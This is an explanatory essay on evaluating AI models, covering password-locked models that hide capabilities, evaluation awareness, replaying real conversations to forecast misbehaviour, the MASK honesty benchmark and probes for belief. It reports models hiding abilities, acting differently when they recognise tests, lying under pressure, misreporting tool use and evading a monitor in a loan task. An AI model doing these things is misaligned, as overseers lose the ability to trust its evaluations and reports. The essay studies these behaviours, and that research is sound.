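Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password. The models learned to imitate a strong model when the password was present and a much weaker one when it was absent. The researchers then tried to bring out the hidden ability without the password. They knew what score a fully successful method would reach because they could also run the models with the password.

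They distinguish exhibiting an ability from possessing it. A model exhibits an ability when it gives good responses to a representative set of inputs, but it can possess the ability without exhibiting it, as long as some reasonable prompt would bring it out. A prompt that contains a French–English dictionary isn't reasonable in a test of translation, just as one that contains the correct sum isn't reasonable in a test of addition.

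The main tasks were writing programs, solving mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice questions and explaining faults in code. One way to bring out the model's hidden ability was to train it further on demonstrations, which are examples of good answers. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter contains much less information than a worked solution. Training on demonstrations from one area of mathematics also improved performance in the other areas.

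The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from a fairly weak model, the locked model often stayed far below the score it got with the password, however many it received. This is a problem for anyone testing a model that may be better at a task than the people who write the demonstrations.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried rewarding correct answers without giving any demonstrations. In one method, the model wrote 640 answers in each round and trained on the best 64. Such methods recovered most of the ability in programming and in explaining faults, provided the model's initial answers without the password were good enough. They did worse in mathematics, where the weak model found few correct solutions. A round produces about 64 correct answers if one in ten is right, but usually one or none if only one in 1,000 is right, so nearly all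 of the 64 used for training are then wrong answers picked at random.

Recovering a planted ability is good evidence that a method works on planted abilities, but other hidden abilities may be harder to find. A password is a simple trigger, whereas a model might show another ability only in complicated circumstances. The researchers also trained the strong behaviour deliberately, which may have made it easier to bring out. In a small experiment, models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it afterwards.

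Suppose a method recovers 95% of every planted ability, and raises an ordinary model's score from 40 to 45. The model's true ability may be well above the 47 we would calculate from that recovery rate (45 ÷ 0.95), because the method may be much worse at finding abilities that nobody planted. If the score rises from 40 to 80 after thousands of demonstrations, the training may have taught the model something new. Thousands of demonstrations might be enough to teach a model to program, which a single demonstration can't do.

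The history of training doesn't determine which conditions are normal for a password-locked model. Training rewarded weak answers without the password just as it rewarded strong answers with it, so by the historical standard a bad program written without the password is not a malfunction. We can still say that the model can write good programs and that users without the password will get bad ones.

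### Recognizing a test

A model may also treat tests differently even if no one has planted a password, because the test itself contains cues, such as exam-style questions. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. It could make the model behave better, as restaurant staff might when they spot an inspector, or more carelessly, if the model concludes that nothing real is at stake.

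The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored how well the models told the two apart, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the highest score in that study was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts of models acting as agents. In its own test of 12 newer models on 746 transcripts, scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of three companies outscored that company's older ones.

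Li and colleagues found that these scores depend on how researchers set up the test. For example, all the models they compared tended to rate real conversations with Claude models as more lifelike than real conversations with other companies' models, so the choice of conversations to represent ordinary use could change the models' ranking. The wording of the question also mattered, and a fixed set of questions lowered some models' scores by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues therefore used a fifth of the transcripts to choose questions for each model. For four models, they checked the chosen questions on transcripts they had held back, as the tester with three prompts did to avoid circular evidence.

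Researchers can also read a model's written reasoning and count how often it mentions a test. *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, March 2026) discusses a result from a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. The study examined an experimental run that was part of the training of OpenAI's o3. On alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of samples in which the model mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The run trained the model's capabilities and included no alignment tests. On capability tests the share stayed at zero, so the model hadn't just started to mention alignment tests everywhere.

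OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when OpenAI had the model redo 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In Apollo Research's tests, Astra's rate was 41.1% at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. The rate therefore varies with the test and the reasoning setting, so an evaluator can't correct for it using a single figure. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

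### Silence and false alarms

Counting how often a model mentions being tested can understate its evaluation awareness, because it may recognize a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK's AI Security Institute. The newer model, Opus 4.6, mentioned a test without prompting less often than Opus 4.5 did (2.3% versus 11.0%), but it identified more of the tests when asked after the interaction (45.5% versus 12.5%).

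Asking can overestimate how often a model recognizes tests, because the question may make it consider something it hadn't considered before. The 45.5% therefore doesn't show that Opus 4.6 recognized those tests while doing them. Li and colleagues treat the rate from asking as an upper bound on how often a model would notice by itself, and the rate of mentions as a lower bound. The upper bound depends on the model answering honestly, which they didn't test.

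Mentions of tests can overstate awareness too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model called Beam mentioned tests in safety evaluations and in real use. The rates were similar except in evaluations that tried to trick the model into breaking its rules. In those, Beam sometimes remarked that the user was trying to trick it, which could just as well be true of a real user. A mention may also be too vague to count as a belief about the present conversation. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that models sometimes used "evaluation" and "training" almost interchangeably, or went back and forth between them.

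Recognizing a test does not always affect what a model does. In the joint study of o3, remarks about alignment tests affected how often the model misbehaved, but Anthropic reported that signs of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.8 appeared to have only modest effects on its behaviour. If a model gives the same answer whether or not it recognizes the test, recognition is not a reason to reject that answer.

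An evaluator might decide that conditions are normal only when the model doesn't recognize the test, and discard every run in which it mentions one. OpenAI made a comparison of this kind. Astra had 53% fewer serious misbehaviour flags than GPT-5.6 Sol across all the replayed coding tasks, and about 57% fewer on the tasks where neither model's reasoning showed signs that it was aware of being tested. So the difference between the models doesn't seem to depend on the runs in which they mentioned a test. But this method keeps any run in which a model recognized the test without saying so.

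Measurements inside a model might detect when it recognizes a test without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that probes could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six open models they examined, although at least 93.9% of each model's replies contained no sign of awareness. The probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The models may have recognized tests and rarely said so, or the probes may have responded to differences in style between benchmark questions and ordinary chat.

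To decide between such explanations, we would need to know independently when a model has recognized a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to make this possible by training a model to add the symbol § to its reply whenever it recognized a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. The symbol appeared in 99.7% of replies to a set of multiple-choice exam questions. It appeared in only 5% of replies to a set of harmful requests, but in 94.3% when the researchers added to the prompt that the conversation was an evaluation. None of the methods they tried could reliably predict the symbol from the model's internal activity before it appeared.

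This signal is less reliable than a password. Greenblatt and colleagues put the password in the prompt themselves, so they knew when it was there. Donnelly and colleagues have to infer from the symbol whether the model recognized a test. The 5% may mean that the model thought most of the harmful requests were real, or that it recognized them as tests but left out the symbol.

Making tests more realistic would help, but some tasks are suspicious in themselves. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes between two sources of a model's awareness of being tested: the task, and the surroundings, such as an unconvincing set of files. Evaluators can improve the files, but if they want to know what a model would do in a high-stakes job that nobody yet gives to models, the model could reasonably suspect a test however good the files are.

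### Replaying real conversations

For more ordinary tasks, an evaluator can build tests from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a method that OpenAI has tried on its own models. The researchers cut off a real ChatGPT conversation after one of the user's messages and have an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checks the reply for various kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers use the results to forecast how the model will behave after release. They later run the same checks on its real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

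The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool, and fixed the forecasts before they looked at the real rates. They also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models. Replaying conversations predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A set of prompts that OpenAI had chosen because they caused trouble for earlier models predicted it in 7.

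But assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor was about as accurate overall, since many of the rates had hardly changed. The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the software in the replay and in the real product. A test that uses real requests can therefore still get other background conditions wrong.

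Replaying conversations largely solved the problem of models recognising tests in chats. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked it to identify the tests, it picked out at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each traditional evaluation. But it classified only 5.12% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real ones. Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from people trying out the model or wanting help with school assignments.

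It is less clear whether the method works when a model uses tools, because the evaluator has to simulate files and services that may have changed since the original conversation. In coding tasks, Astra showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of its replays, compared with 0.76% of the original conversations. The simulation may have been unconvincing, or Astra may mention tests more often than the mix of models that produced the originals. When OpenAI asked another model to pick the real conversation from each pair, it chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

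A more basic limitation is that real conversations seldom come with a correct answer to check the reply against. There is none, for example, when someone asks ChatGPT which of two job offers to accept. The rates of misbehaviour in this study come from a model acting as a grader, and the researchers used the same grader for the forecast and the real conversations. Suppose 10% of replies contain a false statement, but the grader flags only 4% of all replies. If it misses the same share both times, the forecast and the measured result will both be 4%. The forecast will look perfect, although the true rate is two and a half times as high. Agreement between the two figures is good evidence that the replay resembles real use, but not that the grader is accurate.

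An evaluator could have people check a random sample of real replies. That would give an independent standard for questions with known answers, such as what the capital of Australia is. For difficult questions, the checkers would need the time and expertise that benchmark reviewers have often lacked.

### Whose usage?

An evaluator can avoid both definitional and evidential circularity by defining normal conditions as the usual ones and collecting records of use before looking at any scores. But the evaluator still has to choose whose requests to count.

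Suppose people ask two models for facts and for long calculations. Model A gets 5% of the facts and 40% of the calculations wrong, while Model B gets 10% of the facts and 20% of the calculations wrong. These rates are the same whoever asks. Among the general public, 90% of requests are for facts, so Model A's overall error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%. At an accountancy firm, only 30% are for facts. The table gives the results for both models.

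| Whose requests | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| **General public** (90% facts, 10% calculations) | 8.5% | 11% |
| **Accountancy firm** (30% facts, 70% calculations) | 29.5% | 17% |

Model A is better for the public and Model B is better for the firm. If w is the share of requests that are calculations, Model A's error rate is 5% + 35% × w and Model B's is 10% + 10% × w. The two are equal when w is 20%, so a small change in the mix of requests could reverse the ranking even though neither model has changed.

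A model's error rate also depends on whether we count requests or users. Suppose 1,000 people each ask Model A for one fact, while a single firm sends it 9,000 calculations. The model gets 50 of the facts and 3,600 of the calculations wrong. Its error rate is 36.5% if we weight every request equally, but about 5% if we weight every user equally. One customer with an automated system could therefore change what is statistically normal for a model without changing anything for its other users. Millikan made a similar point about averages when she imagined sending every mouse but one into outer space.

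Samples of real conversations also leave some users out. Williams and colleagues included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded ChatGPT Enterprise customers, developers who connect their own software to the models, and any conversation with an attached file. They also tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. OpenAI notes that people who volunteer to share their chats may avoid sensitive subjects, and that AI use has changed since WildChat was collected.

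A change in the model can itself change how people use it. Suppose a new version of Model A gets 4% of facts and 30% of calculations wrong, both lower rates than the old version's. People notice the improvement and start to send it as many calculations as questions about facts. Its overall error rate is then 17%, twice the old 8.5%. Someone who compared only the overall rates would conclude that the new version was worse.

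Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by publishing a separate error rate for each kind of request, so that the firm and the public can each weight the rates by their own mix of requests. But the kinds have to be narrow, because if the firm's calculations are longer than the ones in the evaluator's sample, the 40% error rate may be too low for them.

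## Measuring honesty by comparing answers across prompts

A model that names Canberra as Australia's capital in response to one prompt and Sydney in response to another may have made a mistake the second time, or it may have lied. Lying is usually defined as saying something one believes to be false, intending someone else to accept it as true. Checking answers against a key doesn't distinguish lies from sincere mistakes, because "Sydney" is wrong either way. An evaluator who wants to measure honesty has to find out what the model believes or use a substitute measure that doesn't involve belief.

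### Truthfulness instead of honesty

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, took the second course. They distinguish three properties of a system:

- It is truthful if every statement it makes is true.
- It is honest if it believes every statement it makes.
- It is undeluded if everything it believes is true.

An honest system is also truthful if it is undeluded, but it may not be if it has false beliefs. A system that makes no statements and has no beliefs is honest, undeluded and truthful, so developers also need to aim for useful answers.

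Evans and colleagues propose holding AI systems to a standard of truthfulness, partly because it is unclear what it means for a system to believe something. A developer who wanted to deceive people could also build a system that nobody can interpret, so that no one could show it was dishonest. And a large system may have no single part that lies. Evans and colleagues compare this to a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something her colleagues know to be false.

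They also describe a loophole called strategic delusion. If training rewards a system both for saying something false and for being honest, the system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. For example, a travel company that profits when customers think Sydney is Australia's capital could train a model to believe this too, and the model would then pass any test of honesty.

Since no system can avoid every falsehood, the proposed standard forbids only negligent ones. A negligent falsehood is a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, made when an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised this. Answering "Sydney" when a user simply asks for the capital of Australia would be negligent, but it might not be if the user had pasted in a document saying that the government had moved there.

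Evans and colleagues define lying without referring to the speaker's beliefs. In their definition, a lie is a false statement that has been strongly selected to benefit the speaker, with little or no selection for truth. We could test for this by changing the circumstances and checking whether the statement changes with the facts or with what benefits the speaker.

The drawback is that someone has to decide what is true. The proposal includes official bodies that would rule on disputed statements, and Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could take them over and use them for propaganda or censorship. Benchmark answer keys have the same weakness on a smaller scale, because the experts who write them have often been wrong. A test of honesty seems to avoid this problem, because it compares the model's statements only with the model's beliefs.

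But identifying those beliefs requires specifying normal conditions. Evans and colleagues suggest attributing to a system beliefs that predict its behaviour "in situations where it acts competently", and add that these beliefs don't need to explain what it does when it malfunctions. This is reasonable, but it is hard to tell when a system is acting competently without checking whether its answers are right.

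### How the MASK benchmark identifies a lie

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, took the first course and tried to measure belief. The benchmark has 1,500 examples, 500 of which are private. Each is built around a proposition with one part left open, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 {was/was not} above 5%". (It was 11.4%.) The test has four steps:

1. **Apply pressure.** The model receives a prompt, written by a person, that gives it a reason to say something false. For example, the prompt may ask it to continue a draft that contains a falsehood, or to defend a false statement it has already made.
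2. **Ask neutrally.** The system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) is now just "You are a helpful assistant." The model gets a direct question about the proposition three times. If the proposition is of the yes-or-no kind, it also gets two related questions. If the answers are inconsistent, the model counts as having no belief.
3. **Extract the answers.** A second model acts as judge and decides which version of the proposition each reply commits to. A remark such as "some people say" commits to neither.
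4. **Compare.** A program compares the pressured statement with the neutral answer to measure honesty. It compares the neutral answer with the truth to measure accuracy.

The table applies these rules to the capital of Australia.

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Honest | Accurate |
| Canberra | Sydney | Lie | Accurate |
| Sydney | Sydney | Honest | Inaccurate |
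| Sydney | Canberra | Lie | Inaccurate |

In the last row, the model gives a true answer that it believes is false. The honesty column doesn't depend on which city is the capital, so an error in the answer key would affect only the accuracy column.

Honesty scores depend on the judge. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their final labels agreed with the automatic ones in 86.4% of cases. They did not check separately whether each false statement was meant to deceive, but they tried to write scenarios in which the output could plausibly mislead someone, such as a request for a press statement.

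In one group of examples, the system prompt privately gives the model some facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. Ren and colleagues skip the second step here, asking no neutral questions and assuming the model believes the facts because they are in the prompt. According to Scale Labs' *MASK*, which describes the benchmark and ranks models on it, this group makes up 27% of the private examples.

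### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models in early 2025. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. When they ran each pressure prompt ten times, GPT-4o lied at least once in 63.0% of the examples.

Across 27 of the models, the rank correlation with the amount of computation used in training was 87.3% for accuracy and −59.9% for honesty. A rank correlation is 100% if two orderings match exactly and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. Models trained with more computation tended to know more, but also to lie more.

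The second result depends partly on how the benchmark scores missing beliefs. The honesty score is 100% minus the percentage of lies, so a model scores higher if it evades questions or has no consistent belief. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate of lying, 13.1%. Its honesty score was therefore 86.9%, although it answered honestly in only 13.9% of the examples. In the remaining 73%, it either evaded the question or had no consistent belief to contradict.

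A commenter on the LessWrong post for *The MASK Benchmark* suggested a score that leaves out such cases. If we count only honest answers and lies, Llama 3.2 1B was honest 51% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, which reverses their order. Ren and colleagues also excluded examples in which a model had no belief. The correlation between computation and honesty was still negative but weaker, and it disappeared when they used the results from ten runs.

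Later models score much higher. The top honesty score on Scale Labs' ranking, which uses the private examples, is 96.28%. It was 96.13% in September 2025, according to an older copy of the ranking, Scale AI's *MASK*. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives 95.4% for that model and 90.3% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

These scores do not mean that the models were openly honest 95% of the time. Scale Labs reports that evasions and missing beliefs make up about 25% to 35% of the results for each model. If that holds for the top model, it was openly honest in 61% to 71% of the examples.

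The choice of prompts also favours later models. The prompt writers tested the pressure prompts on seven models from 2024, and one of their filters required that a model respond deceptively. The 2025 figures therefore don't estimate how often models lie in ordinary use, and some of the later improvement may be due to this selection, as with Humanity's Last Exam.

The scores have nevertheless influenced decisions. According to the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI adopted a limit of 50% dishonesty on MASK, and soon afterwards released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said that the model was meant for programming and that few people would use it as a general assistant. This is a claim about the model's normal conditions, and it may be correct, but xAI made it after seeing the score. It could have limited the rule to general assistants from the start.

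### Can a model lie when asked plainly?

Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as its answer to a factual question when it is under no direct pressure to lie, provided that its answers to related questions are consistent. The neutral conversation is therefore MASK's normal condition. Some research on lie detectors uses a similar notion, called default belief.

Under MASK, whatever a model consistently says in the neutral conversation counts as its belief, so the model cannot lie there, although its answer can be wrong. Suppose a developer trains a model to tell everyone that Sydney is Australia's capital, but the model still plans trips to parliament correctly. The two related questions might reveal the inconsistency. MASK would then classify the model as having no belief about the capital, which would raise its honesty score. If the developer also trained it to give matching answers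 to the related questions, the model would count as honest but inaccurate.

This parallels Fodor's result about beliefs that arise normally. How much it matters depends on the subject. A model has little obvious reason to lie when someone plainly asks it for the capital of Australia, but a plain question about whether it cheated on its last task itself creates pressure to lie.

Ren and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence for their definition. Larger models pass the consistency checks more often, which suggests that the neutral answers reflect something stable. Also, after GPT-4o had answered under pressure, they asked it whether it had told the truth, using a question meant to take it out of its role. Its answers agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases labelled as honest or as lies. But this question works by removing the pressure, so the evidence depends on the same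 assumption as the definition, that the model is candid when it isn't under pressure.

### Stick insects and poker players

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that nobody yet has examples that we can confidently label as strategic deception by a model, by which they mean a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They give three reasons why such labels are hard to assign, and use MASK as one of their main examples. They acknowledge that MASK was designed to compare how often models lie, which doesn't require each label to be as reliable.

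Smith and colleagues want to detect strategic deception, so the first problem is to distinguish it from reflex. A stick insect deceives predators with its body and can't stop doing so. An opossum plays dead only when it feels threatened, but it does so by instinct. A poker player's bluff is strategic because she chooses it based on what she expects her opponent to conclude, and she would play differently if she expected something else.

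We often need further experiments to distinguish an attempt to mislead from a learned response. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical, the second explanation is more likely. Similarly, researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. Its answers to Alice contradict its answers to everyone else, but it probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

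This objection is weaker against MASK than against a benchmark of strategic deception, because someone who lies out of habit still lies. But the definition that Ren and colleagues adopt includes an intention to make the listener believe the statement, and a reflexive answer may not involve that intention.

### The guard under the White House

The second problem is role-play. In one MASK example, the system prompt assigns the model the role of a secret service agent who guards classified documents under the White House and is the only person who knows about an incident there. The President arrives and asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a scene like one from a thriller, describing the agent's rigid posture and racing pulse before having him assure the President that everything was secure. This contradicts the facts in the prompt, so it would count as a lie. But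 actors and novelists aren't lying when they say false things as part of a fiction, and the model may have been doing the same.

Smith and colleagues asked several of Google's models whether they would be likely to encounter each MASK system prompt in real use. For comparison, they included system prompts that developers had written for real products. All the models except Gemma 3 27B rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than the real ones, and larger, newer models generally gave the MASK prompts the lowest ratings. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person who would write each prompt, it often guessed AI safety researcher or AI engineer for the MASK prompts, but rarely for the real ones.

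As Smith and colleagues acknowledge, asking models about realism may overstate how often they would notice the artificiality by themselves, just as asking can overstate evaluation awareness. The stage directions in Gemini's reply are better evidence because nobody had asked about realism.

Ren and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They left out obvious fiction, silly requests such as "Say that the Moon is made of cheese", and invented names like "ABC Company" that make a prompt look like a test. They could also reply that an operator might use one of their less theatrical prompts with real customers. In one, a church's assistant knows that its building has rodents and has to answer a visitor's question about them. A false answer would mislead the visitor whether or not the model was playing a part.

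That reply is enough for someone who wants to protect the visitor, but it doesn't show that the model lied. One experiment by Ren and colleagues suggests that some of the false statements came from following instructions. When they added an instruction to be honest and truthful, the honesty score rose by 12.2 percentage points for Llama 2 7B and 8.8 for Llama 2 13B.

The church example also shows that the benchmark can miss falsehoods. The model admitted that the staff knew about the rodents, which was the only point the benchmark checked, so the reply did not count as a lie. But the model also told the visitor that the rodents stayed well away from the sanctuary and that the church had hired a pest control company, though the prompt included neither detail. Smith and colleagues had another model judge whole conversations. That model often disagreed with MASK's labels, frequently because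 it detected falsehoods of this kind.

### "You are Qwen"

The third problem is that a prompt may change what the model believes. If it does, a statement that contradicts the neutral answer may be sincere.

Smith and colleagues gave Google's Gemini a system prompt saying that it was Qwen, a model from another company. They then told it that it could stop role-playing and asked it to describe itself. It still said that it was Qwen, and normally only convincing evidence or contrived prompts changed its answer. But when the system prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen", the same request made it identify itself as Gemini again. The request also nearly always worked with MASK's system prompts. Smith and colleagues conclude that "You are Qwen" had changed Gemini's belief about its identity.

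Another explanation is that Gemini was following its instructions. "You can stop roleplaying now" cancels an instruction to pretend, but it doesn't obviously cancel an instruction that never mentioned pretending. Smith and colleagues reject this explanation because Gemini did not persist in the same way with implausible or fictional characters, even when the prompt told it to adopt them. Plausibility would matter if the prompt were changing Gemini's beliefs, but a model might also follow plausible instructions more faithfully than implausible ones. The experiment shows that models can persist in some false statements much more firmly than in others, but not whether they believe them.

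The safeguards in MASK address this problem. Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that claim to present new evidence, because a model might reasonably change its mind in response. They also tried to set the scenarios in years covered by the models' training data and avoided questions on which people widely disagree. The consistency checks are less relevant because they all use the neutral conversation. They show that the model gives the same answer when asked again or in different words, but not that it keeps the belief under the pressure prompt.

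For a given prompt, evidence for either the second or third problem can also be evidence against the other. If Gemini drops its MASK persona as soon as someone asks and finds the scenario implausible, the prompt probably hasn't changed Gemini's beliefs. The evidence from Smith and colleagues therefore gives more reason to worry about role-play in MASK than about belief change.

### Five possible ways out

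Smith and colleagues consider five ways of avoiding these problems, and think that each helps without solving them.

The first approach is to look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its reason for making them. We then don't have to establish an intention to deceive, but we still have to know what the model believes and decide whether statements it makes while playing a role count.

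The second is to read the model's written reasoning. If it writes that the capital is Canberra but that it will say Sydney to please the customer, the label is hardly in doubt. We learn much less if it writes nothing like this. Counting every such case as honest would miss any lie that the model didn't spell out, and Smith and colleagues expect that more capable models may need to spell out less.

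A third option is to give the model a known belief by training it on documents that describe an invented fact as true. With the password-locked models, researchers could confirm the planted ability by entering the password, but to confirm a planted belief, we have to question the model or watch what it does, so we need to know which conditions reveal its beliefs. Smith and colleagues cite a study by Slocum and others which found that this training sometimes fails to implant the belief, particularly if the belief is implausible.

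The fourth is to study models that act as well as talk. If we know what a person wants and what she does, we can often work out what she believes. This is harder with a chatbot, because we are unsure what it wants, if anything, and nearly everything it does is talk. A model that edits files or makes bookings might act in ways that contradict its statements. This approach seems the most promising of the five, although actions can also have simple causes. Smith and colleagues describe a model that was rewarded in training for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities and penalised by a monitor for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the other applicants more critically. That could be a plan to fool the monitor or just a habit that training had reinforced.

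Finally, researchers could develop lie detectors on simple cases and hope that they also work on strategic deception. The detectors might, but nobody could test this without reliably labelled examples of strategic deception.

### The "See the Capital" tour

A single pair of answers can fit either a lie or a sincere error. Suppose a company sells a bus tour of Sydney called "See the Capital". Its system prompt includes the tour's name and a warning that the company will close unless more people book. A customer asks which city is the capital of Australia, and the model answers "Sydney". In a neutral conversation, the same model answers "Canberra" three times and says that the federal parliament is in Canberra. Under MASK's rules, the answer to the customer is a lie.

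This is the right verdict if the model's belief persisted. It still represented Canberra as the capital when it replied, and said "Sydney" to sell the tour. But the name of the tour might have led the model to take Sydney for the capital, as a false document might. In that case its belief changed with the prompt, and "Sydney" was a sincere error. (The MASK researchers might have rejected this prompt because it contains misleading information.)

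Asking the model afterwards whether it told the truth may not show whether it lied or was misled. If the question takes it out of its role as the company's assistant, a model that lied may admit that the answer was false, but a model that was misled may say the same after going back to what it learned in training. If each would retract the answer 95% of the time, a retraction is no evidence either way.

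It is more useful to separate the two parts of the prompt, the misleading name and the pressure to sell. The table shows the answers we should expect from the model if only one part is responsible.

| The company's prompt contains | If the model is lying to sell the tour | If the name has misled it |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | Canberra | Canberra |
| **The pressure to sell** | Sydney | Canberra |
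| **The misleading name** | Canberra | Sydney |
| **Both** | Sydney | Sydney |

MASK compares only a neutral answer with a pressured one, which corresponds to the first and last rows, where the two explanations predict the same thing. The middle rows, which have the pressure alone or the name alone, can distinguish them. If the model answers "Sydney" in 80 of 100 runs with the pressure alone and in 5 of 100 with the name alone, the pressure is mainly responsible. The pressure and the name might also work together, for example if the model accepts the misleading name more readily when it has a reason to.

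An answer that depends on the pressure could still be role-play or a reflex. To test for role-play, we could tell the model in some runs that the conversation is a script for training sales staff, and in others that the customer is about to pay for a flight to see the parliament. If it says "Sydney" only when told the conversation is a script, we have little reason to call it a liar. To test for a reflex, we could have the customer mention having worked in the parliament in Canberra. A strategic liar would then have a reason to drop the claim, but a model that agrees with the company out of habit might keep making it.

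We could also test how the model acts by having the customer ask it, in the same conversation, to book a flight to the city where the parliament sits. If it books Canberra after naming Sydney as the capital, it probably had the right answer available when it named Sydney. If it books Sydney, that is some evidence of a sincere error, but a model that was lying might also book the wrong city to keep its story consistent.

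## Looking for belief and error inside the model

If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital but books a flight to Canberra, we have some evidence of what it believes. But we are still inferring the belief from behaviour, which the prompt might have changed. Researchers have therefore looked for beliefs in a model's activations. If some state there marked sentences as true or false even when the model lied, we wouldn't need to find a prompt that makes the model answer honestly. We would still need to check that we had found the right state, which researchers usually do with sentences they already know to be true or false.

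### Training a probe

A probe receives a model's activations but not the text that produced them. Suppose we want a probe that separates true sentences from false ones. We collect 1,000 sentences, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and label each one true or false. We then run each sentence through the model and record the activations at one layer, often for the last token. This gives a list of several thousand numbers, h, for each sentence. A common kind of probe turns the list into a single number between 0 and 1:

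p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is close to 1 for the sentences we labelled true and close to 0 for the others. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and p rises as the activations move along it. After training, we test the probe on new sentences.

The labels record what is true, so we can interpret p as the model's belief only if the model believes the true sentences and disbelieves the false ones. Suppose the model is wrong about 50 of the 1,000 sentences. A probe that read its beliefs perfectly would match only 950 labels and score 95%. A probe that read something else, such as whether reference works would contain the sentence, might score 98%. Training would favour the second probe because it penalizes the first for detecting the model's mistakes.

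Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend using sentences that we are confident the model gets right. This removes the penalty but leaves only uncontroversial facts. Among such sentences, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being believed by most Westerners, accepted by scientists or easy to verify online. We therefore can't tell from a high score whether the probe detects truth or one of these other properties.

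Even a probe with a perfect score would show only that the model's activations carry information about truth. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that information in Dretske's sense can't be false, so a state that merely carries it can't misrepresent anything. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) also warned that what a successful probe shows about the model is less obvious than it seems.

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that were accurate on the researchers' own sentences, none of which contained a negation. Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method, even when the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences. The probes hadn't detected what the model believed about Paris, since believing that Paris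 is the capital implies disbelieving that it is not.

### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, each a matter of degree. The more fully a state meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

- **Accuracy:** What we read from the state is mostly true on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** The readings are consistent with one another, stay the same when we reword a sentence, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
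- **Uniformity:** The same method of reading the state works for different subjects, such as cities and plants.
- **Use:** The model uses the state, in the way one would use a belief, to determine its output.

Accuracy is required because true beliefs should help explain why models do so well. Herrmann and Levinstein compare finding beliefs in a model to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. We have to start by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, but she can still be wrong about monetary policy.

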